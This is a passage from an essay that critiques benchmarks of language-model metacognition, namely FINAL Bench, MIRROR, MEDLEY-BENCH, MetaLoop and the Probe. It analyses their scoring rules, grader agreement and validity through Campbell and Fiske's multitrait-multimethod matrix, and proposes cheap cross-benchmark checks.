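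However, more correct final answers accounted for less than 1% of the gain. Given the weight of correctness in the total score, it rose by less than one point out of 100. Unless nearly all the answers were already right, the instructions mostly led the models to write the visible search for errors that the rubric rewards, rather than to get more answers right.

Another of FINAL Bench's findings is that tasks with low scores before the review gained more from it, with a correlation of −.777. This needs no metacognition either. The gain is the later score minus the earlier one, so a task whose earlier score is low by chance will tend to show a large gain. If the two scores were unrelated and equally variable, we would expect

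*correlation between earlier score and gain = −1 / √2 ≈ −.71*

MIRROR comes closer to testing control. Wang used each model's results on 5,000 questions to find its weak subjects, then gave it two-part tasks that drew on different subjects. The confident failure rate is the share of task parts in weak subjects that the model attempted alone and got wrong. It averaged 60.0% with no help and 60.5% when models saw their own earlier scores. It fell to 51.4% when they were also told how to use the scores, and to 14.3% when an outside system made the decision for them.

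The second figure suggests that giving a model information about its weaknesses does not by itself make it more careful. The last figure follows largely from the definition, because parts handed off to a tool or a person do not count as failures. A rule that handed off everything in a weak subject would therefore bring the rate to zero. With a helper who was right half the time, the system's overall success rose only from 37% to 47%. Wang also reports a rate of zero for 20 people, but they got nearly all of the earlier questions right, so this may show that they made few mistakes, not that they knew when to ask for help.

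The "MIRROR gap", one of MIRROR's scores, is the average absolute difference, across eight subjects, between a model's accuracy when it has to bet on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. Wang reports that the gap is positive for every model and takes this as a sign of overconfidence. A positive gap does not show overconfidence, because the calculation does not use confidence and an average of absolute differences cannot be negative. The models were more accurate when they had to bet than when they answered freely.

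The human data for MetaLoop are closer to DeepMind's plan, because 460 people did the same tasks as the models. Petrova and colleagues found that people were too averse to losses while models were overconfident, and that people had a clear advantage only in noticing when a question needed clarification. They also report that accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability. With 12 models, this is weak evidence that the two are separate, because even an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from −.57 to .57.

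### How reliable the graders are

MEDLEY-BENCH's main score combines three equally weighted parts. Formulas determine about 75% of the score and model judges determine the rest, but the judges influence the ranking more than this split suggests because models differ most on the part that depends mainly on the judges' opinion of how well a model argues. Among the 34 models that completed every case, scores on that part range from 43 to 79. Scores on the other two parts, which depend mainly on formulas, range from 50 to 60 and from 51 to 60.

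That third part therefore largely determines the overall ranking. Llama 4 Scout (57.1) beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 (57.0) on the part with no judges, but Scout is 33rd overall and Sonnet is fifth.

The final score is the median of three judges' scores, and no judge grades models from its own family. This limits favouritism, but it would not limit a preference for polished argument that all three judges might share. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and mention human checks of the judges' work, but their results do not include a rate of agreement.

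FINAL Bench does report one, a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 between judges and people. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If two graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.87 means that they agree 93.5% of the time. This is high, though the benchmark's website does not give the number of answers that people checked. This agreement suggests that the judges apply the rubric much as people do, but it does not show that the rubric measures metacognition. If the rubric rewards visible self-doubt, both people and judges will reward it when they apply the rubric.

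Claude Opus 4.6 was both a judge and one of the models tested. It came last before the review and gained the most from it, so there is no sign of simple favouritism. The website's text describes 100 tasks, but its figures describe only 30. VIDRAFT has a commercial interest in the subject because it develops add-on networks that estimate whether a model's answer is wrong, as its *Does Your LLM Know When It's About to Be Wrong?* explains.

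Scoring against an answer key doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it can still produce mistakes. Language models wrote MIRROR's questions, and Wang kept those on which at least two of three other models chose the same answer. The paper appeared before the check on the answers to the two-part tasks was finished. A person who audited 420 automatic labels agreed with 90% of them, and nearly all the disagreements arose because the software had misread a response.

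Each grading error affects the score more on a smaller test. One of the Probe's tasks has only 12 questions. On one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the three winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, but the software marked the answer wrong because it included a middle initial that the answer key lacked.

Oliveira also required at least 90% agreement among the 69 people and a Krippendorff's alpha of at least .25. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, Krippendorff's measures agreement beyond chance. None of the five tasks met both requirements. One had an alpha of .66, and the rest had .13 or less. Oliveira blames ambiguous scoring rules. But the figures were calculated from whether people's responses were right or wrong, so the low agreement may also reflect different people finding different questions hard.

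### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Two benchmarks could be graded perfectly and still measure different abilities. To check whether tests measure the same ability, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

In an invented example, researchers test 50 models on monitoring and planning. They measure each ability twice, once with an automatic test and once with a model judge that reads the models' written work.

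| | Monitoring, test | Planning, test | Monitoring, judge | Planning, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, test | (.90) | | | |
| Planning, test | .35 | (.88) | | |
| Monitoring, judge | **.60** | .20 | (.85) | |
| Planning, judge | .15 | **.55** | .40 | (.86) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities. The bold numbers are correlations between two methods of measuring the same ability. For convergent validity, they should be clearly above zero.

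For discriminant validity, the bold numbers should be higher than .20 and .15, where both the ability and the method differ, and higher than .35 and .40, where different abilities share a method. They are higher than all four, so the scores seem to reflect the abilities more than the methods.

If the judge mostly rewards good writing, the correlation between its two scores might rise from .40 to .80, while the bold numbers might fall to .25 and .30. Both of its scores could still be highly reliable. A researcher who had only the judge's scores might wrongly conclude that monitoring and planning depend on one general ability, because the judge's preference for good writing inflated the correlation.

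### What the published correlations suggest

The benchmarks have published correlations for a few cells of such a matrix, and they look more like the second case.

MIRROR uses five methods to measure whether a model knows which questions are hard for it: betting, skipping, choosing between tasks, using tools, and hedging in its wording. For each of eight models, Wang averaged the ten correlations between pairs of methods. The averages ranged from −.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to .36 for DeepSeek-R1, with a mean of .09. A score from one method is therefore a poor predictor of the score from another.

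The methods may disagree partly because their rules reward different behaviour. A model that bets *w* points gains *w* if it is right and loses *w* if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is *p*, then

*expected gain = w × (2p − 1)*

The best bet is thus the maximum, 10 points, whenever *p* is above 50%, and the minimum otherwise. A model that played perfectly would bet 10 points whether it was 55% or 95% sure, so its bets wouldn't show which. For skipping, a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a skip earns 1, so answering has the higher expected score only if *p* is above 50%. A cautious model might still skip at 60%, even if it judged its chances perfectly.

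MEDLEY-BENCH's judges, by contrast, score four supposedly different abilities: monitoring, control, evaluation and self-regulation. Across models, these scores correlate at .79 to .94. A single dimension, which Abtahi and colleagues call a general articulation factor, accounts for 80% of the variation in the judges' ratings. ADeLe's ratings of question demands overlapped similarly. MIRROR's correlations are not directly comparable with MEDLEY-BENCH's, because MIRROR's are calculated across questions for one model and MEDLEY-BENCH's are calculated across models.

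Some evidence supports the four abilities. Ratings of the same ability correlated at .62 on average, compared with .48 for ratings of different abilities. One rating also predicted behaviour in a follow-up with 11 models, in which the researchers reversed the reported majority view but left the individual arguments unchanged. Models that the judges had rated as relying more on arguments than on numbers were less affected by the reversal, with a rank correlation of −.82.

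The paper's main conclusion, that larger models are better at evaluation but not at control, does not fit its table. Across GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, evaluation scores rose from 46 to 68 and control scores from 62 to 82. Both scores also rose with size among the Gemma 3 models. We would expect this if both scores reflected the same general factor.

To remove that factor, Abtahi and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating from its separate ability scores. Evaluation was then each of the 35 models' weakest ability. This could be because the judges mark evaluation more strictly than the other abilities. Human scores would help to settle this, but the benchmark has none.

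The Probe has two tasks that compare confidence with correctness, so their scores should agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the highest score of the eight models on one (88) and the lowest on the other (41). Across all eight models, the published scores on the two tasks correlate at −.52. The 95% confidence interval runs from −.90 to .29, so the true correlation might be weakly positive, but there is no sign that the tasks measure the same ability.

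Benchmark builders have counted both high and moderate agreement between scores as success. Abtahi and colleagues found that models' rankings in different subject areas correlated at .72 to .92, and took this as support for a general metacognitive ability. The six parts of *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* had a Cronbach's alpha of only .54, which the paper treats as support for the theory that monitoring varies between areas. Either theory may be right, but agreement cannot test a benchmark if either level counts as success. A builder would have to state beforehand which correlations should be high, which should be low and what result would count as failure.

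### Comparing benchmarks through shared models

No study that gave several of these five benchmarks to the same models has turned up. The published tables overlap a little, though. MIRROR and the Probe appear to have four models in common:

| Model | Probe, average of four tasks | MIRROR, confident failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5 | 69% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 68.5 | 48% |
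| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.8 | 39% |

Higher scores are better on the Probe and lower failure rates are better on MIRROR, so the two benchmarks rank these four models in exactly opposite orders. This could be chance, since two unrelated rankings of four models are exact opposites one time in 24. The scores also measure different things, because the Probe mainly tests judgements, while MIRROR's failure rate depends on whether a model decides to go ahead.

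Benchmarks seem to agree more closely on other small sets of shared models, but for no good reason. MEDLEY-BENCH and MIRROR share at least four models, and MEDLEY-BENCH's main score ranks those four in the same order as the MIRROR gap, which does not measure confidence. DeepSeek-V3 may be a fifth shared model, depending on the version, and including it would break the match.

Even if the benchmarks ranked many models alike, that agreement could come from the models' response habits. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would succeed and found that each model's tendency to say yes carried over from one benchmark to another. Two tests that penalise overconfidence could therefore agree because some models say yes more readily, even if no model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. The study corrected for each model's overall rate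 of yes answers before comparing predictions, and a comparison of metacognition benchmarks would have to do the same.

### What reviews find about benchmarks in general

Other language model benchmarks have these problems too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on such benchmarks and found that only about 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The newer metacognition papers often do better on this point. Wang and Oliveira, for example, both give intervals for their main results.

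Kearns argues that benchmarks need convergent and discriminant validity too. MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 are all labelled as mathematics benchmarks, but that alone does not show that they measure the same kind of reasoning.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to 56 benchmarks. It assigns each benchmark a concept, ranks models on every benchmark, and checks whether the rankings agree more closely between benchmarks that share a concept than between those that do not. The same procedure could be applied to metacognition benchmarks if enough models had been tested on them.

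A smaller study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), adapted psychological tests for language models and compared each with an outside benchmark of the same ability. Scores on abstract picture puzzles correlated at .87 with ARC-AGI-2, another puzzle test, but at only .09 with an average of 11 general benchmarks. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske looked for, though the .87 correlation comes from only six models.

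A card-sorting test of mental flexibility did less well, correlating at .24 with an outside test of task-switching across ten models. The 95% interval runs from about −.46 to .76, so the two tests might measure nearly the same thing or have nothing in common. The combined score of all the psychological tests correlated at .86 with the general benchmarks, and the paper presents this as validation. The correlation supports the combined score as a measure of general capability, but it also suggests that the score adds little to ordinary benchmarks.

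### What a builder can claim before validation

Builders can fairly reply that validating a benchmark requires results from many models, which other groups will supply only if the benchmark is available. The reasonable course is to publish early and limit the claims.

Oliveira is more careful than most, limiting the main claim to one model and one set of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a confidence of 100 on 11 of 12 factual questions and 95 on the other, even though it got some of them wrong. A company that sent answers to a human reviewer whenever the model's confidence fell below 80 would have sent none of these. This result is useful to a company with similar questions, even if the Probe does not measure metacognition.

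Oliveira also predicted that if the Probe measured a mature human ability, people's scores would correlate with their education at .30 or higher. The correlation was −.07, and Oliveira dropped the claim that the Probe applies to people and models alike. The models' scores correlated at .64 with their results on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but with eight models the interval included zero, so Oliveira claimed no external validity.

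*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes a metacognition entry to the DeepMind contest and Turn Bench, a set of strategy games that won a prize there for testing executive functions such as planning. zxsimon argues that a good test should either closely match the work a model will do or give stable results when the prompt and context change. Turn Bench "achieves neither", zxsimon writes, though it still shows how models make decisions in particular games.

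Before a benchmark is validated, its builder can report what models did, on which questions and under which instructions. A ranking of models by metacognition would first have to pass the five checks set out at the start.

Researchers could collect the evidence for those checks at little expense. Oliveira ran the Probe on eight models in about three hours for under $50, and Wang estimates that MIRROR takes three hours per model. If researchers ran the Probe, MIRROR and MEDLEY-BENCH on the same 20 models, a correlation of .50 between two of the benchmarks would have a 95% confidence interval from .07 to .77. That would be enough to show that the two benchmarks had something in common, but not to establish how much.
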